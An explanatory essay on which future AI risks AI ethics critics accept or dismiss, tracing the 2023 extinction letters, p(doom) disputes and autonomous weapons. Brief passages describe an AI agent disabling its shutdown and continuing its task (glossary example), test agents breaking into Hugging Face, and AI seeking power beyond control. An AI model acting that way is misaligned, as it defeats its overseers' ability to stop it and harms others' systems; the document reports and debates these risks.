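# Which future AI risks do AI ethics critics accept, and which do they reject as science fiction?

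## Who are the AI ethics critics, and what counts as a speculative risk?

AI ethics critics are scholars and campaigners who study what artificial intelligence does to rights, labour and equality, and who doubt warnings that AI will seize power from humanity or kill everyone. Most of their work concerns harms that already occur, such as biased decisions by automated systems, badly paid data work and tracking by face recognition. Some also warn of harms that lie partly in the future, such as weapons that attack without a human deciding on each target, and surveillance that nobody can escape. A critic can therefore dismiss a machine takeover as science fiction and still be sure that another future harm is coming, so the dispute with AI safety researchers is not simply about whether to care about the present or the future.

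The dispute began before 2026, with arguments over two open letters in 2023, and it returned to the front pages in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this above 10% within ten years (Los Angeles Times, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, 2026). Two weeks later, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called such talk "fear-mongering". She was much more worried about unreliable AI being used where errors can kill people.

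### The critics

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI research team until the company fired her in December 2020. She then founded DAIR (the Distributed AI Research Institute), which says she was fired for raising issues of discrimination in the workplace. DAIR's fellows have included academics, a former Amazon delivery driver and an organiser of online gig workers. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who also worked on Google's Ethical AI team, directs DAIR's research. Hanna wrote the book *The AI Con* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Margaret Mitchell, another former Google researcher, is chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bender, Gebru and Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models, with a fourth author.

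Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in face recognition and other automated systems. Meredith Whittaker, who became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022, is chief advisor to the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that started in 2017 and takes no money from technology companies. Its staff work against commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in a few firms and the lack of public accountability. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, works on responsible AI. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) cites her among the scholars who think that machines with a human-like range of abilities are a long way off.

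These seven people differ in discipline and tone, and none of them can speak for the rest, but they tend to start by asking who builds a system, who gains from it and whom it hurts. A critic in this sense doesn't have to oppose the technology. DAIR's founding belief is that AI's harms are preventable and that AI can do good if a wide range of people take part in making it.

### Sceptics who come from elsewhere

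Several prominent people reach some of the same conclusions through different arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which had great consequences but was absorbed over decades. Their median forecast is that control stays mainly with people and organisations, and that controlling AI becomes a growing part of human work. They present this as a prediction about a technology, and they examine accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend) separately.

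Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and veteran critic of the big AI companies, accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he denies that machines are trying to take over the world now or will do so soon, but he presumes that superintelligent machines will exist eventually. Yann LeCun, who founded the AI company AMI Labs, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both become prominent in warning about AI's dangers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that LeCun rates the risk of AI doom as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

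Marcus and the other outsiders all reject the idea of an imminent AI takeover, but they are more useful here as a rough control group than as members of the AI ethics camp. When Marcus and Bender dismiss the same scenario, they cannot be doing so only because they belong to the same intellectual camp.

### AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers work to prevent severe accidents, misuse or loss of control involving advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the field's best-known early book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state the bleakest position in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers. Others, including Hubinger, work at the companies that build advanced AI.

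Vold and Harris lay out the central argument as follows. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and people may then be unable to control it. We can't infer a system's goals from how capable it is, so a very capable one may have goals at odds with human values. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as improving its own abilities, and some of these may be bad for people. It follows that people could build an AI that threatens humanity's existence, though Vold and Harris decline to say how probable this is. The argument doesn't require a machine to be conscious or hate anyone, and they complain that Hollywood has trained the public to picture such machines.

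The field has no common view of how likely the danger is. Axios reports estimates of 99.99% from the safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from Hinton, who called all such numbers, presumably including his own, "a wild guess". Safety researchers look at present harms as well as the far future. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) drew on more than 100 experts for *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. They sorted the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. They wrote that general-purpose AI already causes real harm, but judged that the systems of the day could not bring about a loss of human control. They made that judgement some months before the AI agent break-ins of summer 2026 became public.

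### Kinds of harm

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm | A harm that people have documented as happening now | A chatbot gives misleading medical advice |
| Anticipated harm | A harm that has not happened, or not on the scale feared, but that someone expects | AI replaces workers across whole professions within a few years |
| Misuse | A person or institution deliberately uses AI to do harm | Criminals use AI to attack a hospital's computers |
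| Loss of control | An AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it | An AI agent disables the means of shutting it down and carries on with its task |
| Takeover | AI systems gain lasting power over people against their will | AI systems run armies and power grids, and no government can remove them |
| Extinction | Every human being dies | An engineered pathogen reaches and kills everyone |
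| Existential risk | A risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects | People survive, but under a tyranny that nobody can ever end |

The terms overlap because they sort harms in different ways. "Present" and "anticipated" describe when a harm occurs, "misuse" and "loss of control" describe how it comes about, and "extinction" describes how large it is. A biological attack carried out with AI's help would be both an anticipated harm and a case of misuse, but it would be an extinction event only if it killed everyone. Most harms fall far short of that. Vold and Harris give the example of nuclear war, which could kill on an unprecedented scale but which experts think is fairly unlikely to end the species. If it did, the cause would more probably be ruined land and scarcity than the explosions themselves.

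Most definitions of existential risk include outcomes that people survive, such as the permanent collapse of civilisation. Vold and Harris found only one author who confines the term to extinction. A critic can therefore deny that AI will kill everyone without rejecting the risk of a permanent tyranny that relies on AI surveillance, which many specialists would also call existential.

### Four senses of "speculative"

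Critics often reject a risk by calling it speculative. The word can mean four things, and a risk may be speculative in only one of these senses.

"Speculative" may mean that the harm has not happened yet. Suppose a hospital plans to install a chatbot that gave misleading advice in a known share of test cases. No patient has suffered yet, but the hospital can estimate how many will. The harm is speculative only in the sense that it is in the future.

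Calling a risk speculative may mean that nobody has measured its probability. The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that insurers set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the RAND Corporation, publicly made much the same point when he called extinction forecasts "prophecies" that rest on untestable assumptions. But the objection also applies to risks from existing systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face. Investigators have published accounts of the break-in, but nobody can yet give a measured rate for such incidents.

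Calling a risk speculative may also mean that nobody has described how we would get from here to the harm. This is Marcus's main objection. He writes that, even granting a superintelligent machine with hostile aims, he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how it would kill every last human. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt seriously and found it weak. They presumably think they have described a path, so people can disagree about whether a risk is speculative in this sense.

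Finally, a risk may be speculative because it depends on a kind of machine that does not exist. The usual takeover story depends on a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every field, whereas criminals can attack a hospital using models on sale today. This sense of "speculative" becomes outdated faster than the others, because what counts as a new kind of machine changes with each generation of systems.

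A takeover by superintelligence is speculative in at least three of these senses, and in all four if Marcus is right. An AI-assisted biological attack has no precedent either. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes the report's "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI adds to the real danger. But the attacker would be human, and people have taken the steps from design to weapon before.

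Safety researchers object to how critics and sceptics use the word "speculative". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes that one can set apart a category of "speculative risk" and then give it low priority. The objection is fair as far as it goes, since a danger that nobody can measure may still be large. But it does not show that this danger is large, and it gives governments no way to rank unmeasured dangers.

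### Four degrees of acceptance

A plain yes or no would flatten what critics say about each risk. Their statements fall more naturally into four degrees.

Critics accept a risk as a present harm when they point to people it hurts now. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* lists typical examples: synthetic rubbish online, theft of creative work, energy-hungry data centres, hidden harm to data workers, and lost jobs. A credible anticipated harm is one that critics expect and want people to act on before it happens. Many critics describe autonomous weapons this way.

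A risk counts as possible but overrated when a critic accepts that it could happen but thinks others exaggerate it. The Prospect essay comes close to this view of biological weapons when it says that AI's help could be hard to put into practice. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues take a similar view of extinction, which they say "cannot be ruled out". A critic who rejects a risk as fiction denies that it is a real possibility. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, does this in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, where he agrees with anyone who thinks a superintelligence turning on its creators sounds like the plot of a science-fiction blockbuster.

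Some statements are hard to classify as accepting or rejecting a risk. Many critics call talk of extinction a distraction, but that is a claim about priorities, and a person can think a risk is real and still resent the attention it gets. The title of Hanna's 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, would suit someone who thinks the risk of extinction is overrated or someone who thinks it is absurd. Some views also depend on the date. Marcus rejects a takeover by 2030 but leaves a later one open, so a single label would misreport his view.

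Four explanations could account for which future risks the critics accept. They may follow the evidence, accepting a future harm once early cases are on record and changing their minds as new cases appear. They may ask for a known path to the harm, in which case they should accept even an unprecedented harm if every step towards it is familiar. They may care who is said to be acting, accepting a danger when a general or a company is behind it but rejecting the same danger when a machine is said to act on its own. Or they may judge a warning by the camp it comes from, and believe a human rights group when they would not believe the same warning from Anthropic.

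## Where did the critics draw the line when extinction warnings became public in 2023?

In spring 2023, two short public statements brought the idea that AI might end civilisation from specialist circles into the news. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in March. The Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy on similar risks, published a one-sentence statement in May. Some critics responded within days and others within months. A few accepted one future harm and rejected another in the same paragraph.

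### What the two statements asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. AI ethics critics worry about propaganda and jobs too, so the quarrel was mostly over the nonhuman minds. The institute's remedies, which had little to do with minds, included new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and "provenance and watermarking" systems to help people tell real images and text from synthetic ones.

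By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed the letter, among them Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Gary Marcus and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The institute said that its signatories did not all agree with it, so signing did not necessarily mean predicting a machine takeover. PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* that some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping.

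The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May, is a single 22-word sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They included Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

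The center kept the statement short so that people could voice their worry without having to agree on much else. The statement names no cause of extinction and no policy, so somebody afraid of an engineered pandemic could sign next to somebody afraid of a superintelligence. Critics who wanted to reject it had to supply a scenario themselves, and they usually chose a conscious machine that turns on its makers.

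### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The institute's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. The footnote listed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* next to it. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-author, the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major, responded on 31 March in a statement published by DAIR (2023).

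They endorsed the call for provenance and watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. They also agreed that decisions about AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", but they didn't want academics to make them either, since most of the academics benefiting from the boom depend on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted a say for the people AI already affects, such as immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of chatbots, and artists whose work companies have taken.

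They rejected the phrases "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence". In their view the minds are imaginary, and talk of them deceives people into trusting whatever a chatbot produces and shifts the blame for it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They were objecting to agency attribution, which means describing a system as acting, wanting or deciding instead of naming the people behind it. They also disliked the institute's advice that society should "adapt" to the disruption AI will cause, because they said the race to build larger models is a series of business decisions made for profit, which regulation can change.

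The four thought the letter was motivated by longtermism, the view that the interests of the vast number of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily on what we do now. They called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. In a footnote, the institute had listed eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused. The four replied that eugenics is a real practice that has done harm since the 19th century and still does.

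The harms they accepted were all under way in 2023: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Only the last concerns the future at all, and only as a trend. Their reply therefore relies on two objections, that digital minds are hypothetical and that blaming them lets companies avoid responsibility. But a harm can be hypothetical without excusing companies. Suppose a power company lets a badly tested AI agent run its grid, and the agent causes a long blackout. In 2023 that harm was hypothetical, yet it could be explained without imagining a mind, and the companies involved would plainly be responsible. The four critics gave no verdict on a case like this, and they did not address the letter's question about losing control separately from its talk of minds.

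Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" in a way that benefited the institute's supporters. She also objected to its priorities, saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The institute answered most of this the same day, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It proposed measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it. It also called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to the environment "deeply concerning", and mentioned its own work towards arms control for autonomous weapons. The two sides therefore listed much the same present harms. The institute's president, Max Tegmark,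 defended the footnote by telling Reuters that citing people only claims that they endorse that sentence. That defence fails for the "Parrots" authors, because the sentence contains "human-competitive intelligence", one of the phrases they were objecting to.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the institute had also cited, objected to the letter for a different reason. Her paper argued that AI already in use could affect people's decisions about climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She thus accepted a link between AI and threats to humanity's existence.

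### Buolamwini and the "hyperbolic jump"

Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* came out that October, and MIT Technology Review ran an excerpt titled *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023). In it, she accepts a future danger in much plainer terms than the four authors did. She says that nobody should build AI into weapons systems, because they could kill, and she backs the ban on lethal autonomous systems that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has long sought. She also says that she doesn't regard AI systems by themselves as an existential risk. She values the campaign because it deals with fatal uses of AI without the "hyperbolic jump" to sentient systems that will destroy all humankind.

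Her argument about weapons starts from problems that already exist. Software wrongly labels people as criminal suspects, police forces use robots, and self-driving cars fail to track pedestrians. Her own study, "Gender Shades", found bias in products from leading technology companies. A weapon that picks its own targets would inherit errors of this kind. She describes no similar path from a biased classifier to a machine with its own ambitions.

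Her explicit argument for the ranking is weaker. She writes that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical sentient ones "because they are real". But being real only makes a harm certain, and a far larger harm could still matter more even if it is less likely. A ban on autonomous weapons is itself partly meant to prevent killings that have not happened yet. She also assumes that her opponents fear sentience, although their central argument doesn't depend on it.

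Her stronger point is that companies could decline to release their tools if they believe those tools could end humanity. The institute answered this sort of challenge by saying that the labs might welcome a pause but feel pressure from competitors, so it wanted a pause that would bind them all.

Buolamwini also gives "x-risk" (existential risk) a new meaning. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her about superintelligence, she said the x-risk she cares about is being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She then named lethal autonomous weapons and the slow killing of people who lose access to health care, housing and work. In her book she ties this to structural violence, the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung's term for the way institutions harm people by keeping them from meeting their basic needs. By her definition, a single patient whom a hospital's software leaves without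 treatment has suffered an existential harm. Safety researchers usually mean something very different when they call a risk existential.

### Why do AI's builders lead the warnings?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, criticised the extinction statement in an essay for Undark. He knows many of the signatories and thinks most are sincere. He reconstructs two scenarios from their public remarks. In one, AI becomes conscious and deliberately wipes out humanity. In the other, which he finds "slightly more plausible", people give AI vast control over infrastructure, defence and markets, and a run of unlikely events then destroys civilisation. He rates the risk of both as low because he sees "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word or pixel to an AI that could form a hostile intent or evade every attempt to contain it.

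Calo offers two reasons why the builders would nonetheless lead the warnings. A hypothetical threat costs them less than fixing the harms they already cause, which takes staff and money that shareholders would rather keep. Talk of extinction also makes the technology look powerful, a charge that many critics have repeated since. Neither reason shows that the warning is false, and Calo doesn't claim that it does. He bases his judgment of the risk itself on the lack of a path to extinction.

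That makes the verdict unusually easy to revise. He was writing about the models of 2023, and in his "slightly more plausible" story people give systems too much control, without any hostile intent. Anyone who shares his reasoning should therefore worry more as companies give systems more control. He also addresses why we can't attend to present and future harms together. He says we could in theory, but money and attention are limited, and the signatories chose the word "priority".

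### "The AI Con" and the probability of doom

Bender returned to the subject with Hanna in *The AI Con* (2025), which they finished in late 2024. The book begins at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked everyone for their p(doom), the probability they gave to AI destroying humanity. The answers ran from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna say such numbers rest on "fantasy rather than data or empirical fact" and let powerful people picture themselves as heroes while turning away from actual victims.

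Bender and Hanna then call the probability of doom "very high" for some people in Detroit. Police there arrested Robert Williams in front of his two daughters in 2020, after software matched his driving-licence photo to footage of a theft that someone else had committed. In 2023 they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar error. The book's other examples are apps that teenagers use to make fake nude images of classmates, and "The Gospel", a system that the Israeli military used to expand its list of targets in Gaza. Bender and Hanna are being ironic about probability, since they give cases and no rate, but unlike the forecasters of extinction, they can point to people who have already been harmed.

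They also expect AI to replace stable careers with gig work, although they laugh at the idea that it could do everyone's job. These claims are consistent because an employer can cut staff after believing a sales pitch, whether or not the software works. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they add that people who truly cared about humanity's future would be working hard to cut carbon emissions. Gebru praised the book on its cover.

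The blogger benthams objects in *"The AI Con" Con* that *The AI Con* describes what AI could do in 2020 and is now out of date. This is a serious objection to anyone who rejects a risk because AI is too weak. It doesn't apply to the arrests, which resulted from AI systems that were weak but used anyway.

| Text | Harms accepted | Rejected | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parrots" authors, DAIR, March 2023 | Exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media, concentrated power | "Powerful digital minds"; an AI utopia or apocalypse | The minds are imaginary, and talk of them hides the builders' responsibility |
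| Mitchell in Reuters, March 2023 | "Active harms" | The pause letter's priorities | Its premises are questionable and suit the institute's supporters |
| Buolamwini, October 2023 | Lethal autonomous systems, false arrests, denied care and housing | Sentient systems that destroy humankind | Demonstrated harms are real; the sentient machine is hypothetical |
| Calo in Undark, 2023 | Bias, surveillance, lost jobs, growing environmental damage | Extinction as a priority | No obvious path from today's models; attention is limited |
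| Bender and Hanna, 2025 | Wrongful arrests, deepfake abuse, automated targeting, worse jobs | Any figure for p(doom) | The figures are fantasy and help to sell AI |

Calo thinks extinction is possible but the risk is overrated, whereas Bender and Hanna treat it as fiction. Mitchell's remarks fit either view.

### What they said in 2026

Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the extinction statement, has since conceded part of the complaint about numerical estimates. She told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be guesswork. She still thinks it would be irresponsible not to discuss the risk.

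If anything, Bender's position has hardened since 2023. In May 2026 she and Hanna devoted an episode of their comedy podcast to a panel on AI's existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, mock a panellist's forecast that superintelligence will arrive within 20 years, and Bender says that it is "never gonna happen". That forecast is much harder to support than the claim she and her co-authors made in 2023 that digital minds were imaginary, which was only about the present. The hosts also gave reasons to doubt the signs of rapid progress. Hanna said that high scores on a coding test tell us little about real work, and Bender said that the test's answers might have been in the training data, but a flawed test shows only that progress is hard to measure.

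When the panellist said that he meant AI agents and not chatbots, Bender described agents as text generators that people have connected to other software, so that "random actions" happen in the world. Hanna said that what matters is how much control people hand over. On this account, an agent could do real damage without being superintelligent, and the blame would lie with whoever connected it. Hanna also predicted that the AI investment boom "is going to pop at some point", without giving a date or probability.

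## Why do critics accept autonomous weapons as a future danger?

The campaign to ban lethal autonomous systems was already ten years old when Buolamwini backed a ban in 2023. It began when nobody could point to a weapon in service that searched for people and attacked them without a human deciding on each attack. Critics who want evidence before they believe in other future harms seem to have made an exception for this one, though several of their objections are moral and don't depend on a prediction. When the campaign began, engineers already had most of the components, such as cheap drones, cameras and software that recognises objects.

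### From a small campaign to "Slaughterbots"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012 and went public in 2013. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) counts almost two hundred non-governmental organisations among its eventual members. One founding member was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics formed in 2009. The campaign copied earlier efforts against landmines and cluster bombs, but it wanted governments to act before the weapons spread, so it demanded a "pre-emptive" ban on developing, making or using "fully autonomous weapons".

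Campaigners have since tended to drop the word "fully". Their newer definition covers any system that, once activated, can use force for a time without further approval and uses sensor data to determine what it hits, where and when. This made the danger less speculative, because some existing weapons seem to fit. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, can loiter for hours and then dive on a radar station it detects. Solovyeva and Hynek argue that the Harpy is not an autonomous weapon because it follows a pre-planned script and attacks equipment, not people. So whether autonomous weapons were a future danger in 2013 depends partly on whose definition one uses.

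In July 2015 Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, presented an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". According to Tegmark (2015), *Open letter on AI weapons*, the Future of Life Institute helped to organise it. Russell and Walsh disagreed about AI takeover. Russell is one of the best-known academics to warn that people may lose control of advanced AI. Walsh later published the paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, which casts doubt on the idea that machines will improve themselves until they far surpass us.

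The signatories were just as mixed. Stop Killer Robots (2015) counted 20,171, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists people linked to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, including its co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price. Barbara Grosz and Francesca Rossi, computer scientists who have worked on AI ethics, also signed. The longer list in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* adds Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who now disagree about AI doom, as well as Noam Chomsky and the arms director of Human Rights Watch.

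Most of today's AI ethics critics were not yet well known when the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons appeared, and several came to the subject through their employers. In 2018 Google staff, including Meredith Whittaker, organised against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that analyses drone footage. Hundreds of academics backed them in an open letter that also called for a treaty against autonomous weapons. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, in a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had signed the 2015 letter.

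In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film it made with Russell, and campaigners screened it for diplomats in Geneva. In the film, an executive shows off a palm-sized drone that carries a small explosive charge and finds its victim by face recognition. Unknown attackers later use swarms of these drones to kill politicians, and then students whose opinions they have worked out from social media. Russell tells viewers at the end that the film only combines technologies we already have. The story has no conscious machines, and people choose all the victims.

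Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, replied in IEEE Spectrum that the plot needs several unlikely things to happen together. Governments would have to mass-produce drones for killing civilians, fail to develop defences, and let large stocks reach terrorists able to coordinate a big attack. He doubted the plot's political assumptions more than its engineering. The two sides disagreed about how the harm could come about, which they could debate using facts about drones, nets, factories and export controls.

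### Which of the arguments need a forecast?

The campaign's central claim is that "Life and death decisions should not be delegated to a machine". This objection doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that robots may one day obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers. Even if he is right, the objection applies, because people would still be killed without a human making that decision.

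One can object that artillery shells can't consider whom they kill either, and that gun crews often fire at a place without knowing who is there. Campaigners can answer that somebody chose to shell that place, but a commander who launches an autonomous drone also chooses its search area. The disagreement is about how much a person must know about a particular target before the decision to kill is really theirs, which no forecast will settle.

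The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, its commander could not foresee what it would do, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use the weapon if no one can fairly be held responsible for such deaths. His argument depends on the modest forecast that the weapons will behave in ways their users can't predict. Governments could make the commander liable for everything the weapon does, though Sparrow thinks that would be unjust.

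His argument does not fit easily with "Stochastic Parrots", which holds a system's builders accountable and so rules out the idea that responsibility disappears when a machine makes the decision. The two positions are compatible if his worry is that builders and commanders, though still to blame, can more easily avoid the blame by saying that the software did it.

Campaigners also object to "digital dehumanisation", in which software turns a person into data, such as a heat signature or a score, and someone then uses force based on that data. This is an objection of principle and does not depend on a forecast, since armies and police forces already treat people this way. However, the objection also applies to a human soldier who fires at a shape on a thermal sight, and few campaigners want to ban thermal sights.

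The argument from errors and bias does depend on a prediction that weapons will inherit the failures Buolamwini describes in existing software, and that these failures will fall hardest on the same groups. There is good evidence of bias in face recognition, but little public data on how often autonomous weapons misidentify people in combat. Arkin's reply is strongest against this argument, because the objection would no longer hold if an army could show that its weapon made fewer mistakes than its soldiers and spread them no more unfairly.

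The 2015 signatories relied mostly on forecasts. They wrote that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", that an arms race was virtually inevitable if any major power pressed ahead, and that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and warlords. Asaro published his own appeal, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a week later, during the week of the 70th anniversary of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The feasibility forecast has held up well. The Kalashnikov forecast has partly come true, since cheap attack drones are widespread but humans still pilot most of them.

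The moral arguments help explain how critics who mock estimates of doom can demand a ban on a weapon that barely exists, since those arguments don't depend on how many such weapons armies will build. But safety researchers could likewise argue that nobody should build a machine its makers can't control, however unlikely it seems that anyone will. Bender and Hanna would presumably reply that engineers know how to make a drone that finds targets, while nobody knows how to make a superintelligence. If so, the moral principle isn't enough by itself, and the critics' position also depends a good deal on what real weapons have done.

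### What has happened in Libya, Gaza and Ukraine

The best-known case comes from Libya. In March 2021, a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on fighting there a year earlier, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target, had hunted down and "remotely engaged" convoys and fighters. The panel said the Kargu-2 was programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability the panel called "fire, forget and find".

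News outlets soon reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel did not report that anyone died in a Kargu-2 attack, or that the drones were operating without human control at the time. The head of STM, the manufacturer, told Nikkei Asia that the drone can't select a target and attack until an operator presses a button. The Libyan case is therefore decent evidence that such a weapon was on a battlefield, but only weak evidence that it killed anyone by itself.

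Unlike a fully autonomous weapon, the system reported in Gaza helped choose targets for strikes that human crews carried out, often on family homes. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software, Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although their own sample had found the system wrong in about one case in ten.

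The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Nobody outside the army has been able to fully check either account.

Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each attack. But if the officers told the truth, the approval was close to a formality, and a treaty that only required a human to press the button would have changed little. AI ethics critics tend to worry more about this kind of nominal human control than about full autonomy. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Whittaker argued that the focus on hypothetical weapons that AI might help people build had drawn attention away from the AI that armies already use for surveillance and targeting.

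The war in Ukraine has pushed weapons closer to autonomy because both armies jam radio signals, and pilots often lose contact with their drones just before impact. Engineers have responded with software that steers the drone over the last stretch, after a human pilot has picked the target and locked on to it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.

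The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in October 2023 that its Scout drone had attacked without human oversight on a small scale. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and choose targets by itself. Both claims need some caution, because Saker sells the Scout and Ukraine is at war with Russia. But jamming gives both sides a strong motive to build drones that don't need a pilot, and little engineering work remains.

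By late 2026 the claims were broader, though not always better documented. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) mentions alarm over autonomous weapons in Sudan and the Middle East as well as Ukraine. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of reporting by the Guardian, says that Israel and the United States used AI targeting for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. As with Lavender, the software proposes targets and people approve them.

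Max Tegmark makes a much stronger claim in Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), where he says that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors". He names no incident. "Slaughterbots" is the title of a film by his institute, which now uses the word for weapons in the field, so it is hard to tell how much autonomy he means. Fully autonomous weapons were also one subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its customer.

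### Suchman on accuracy and autonomy

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology and member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, separates two questions that people conflate when they talk about precision weapons: whether the weapon hit what it was aimed at, and whether the person targeted was a legitimate target. A missile can land exactly where its operators intended even when the label that made someone a target, such as "suspected militant", is little more than a guess.

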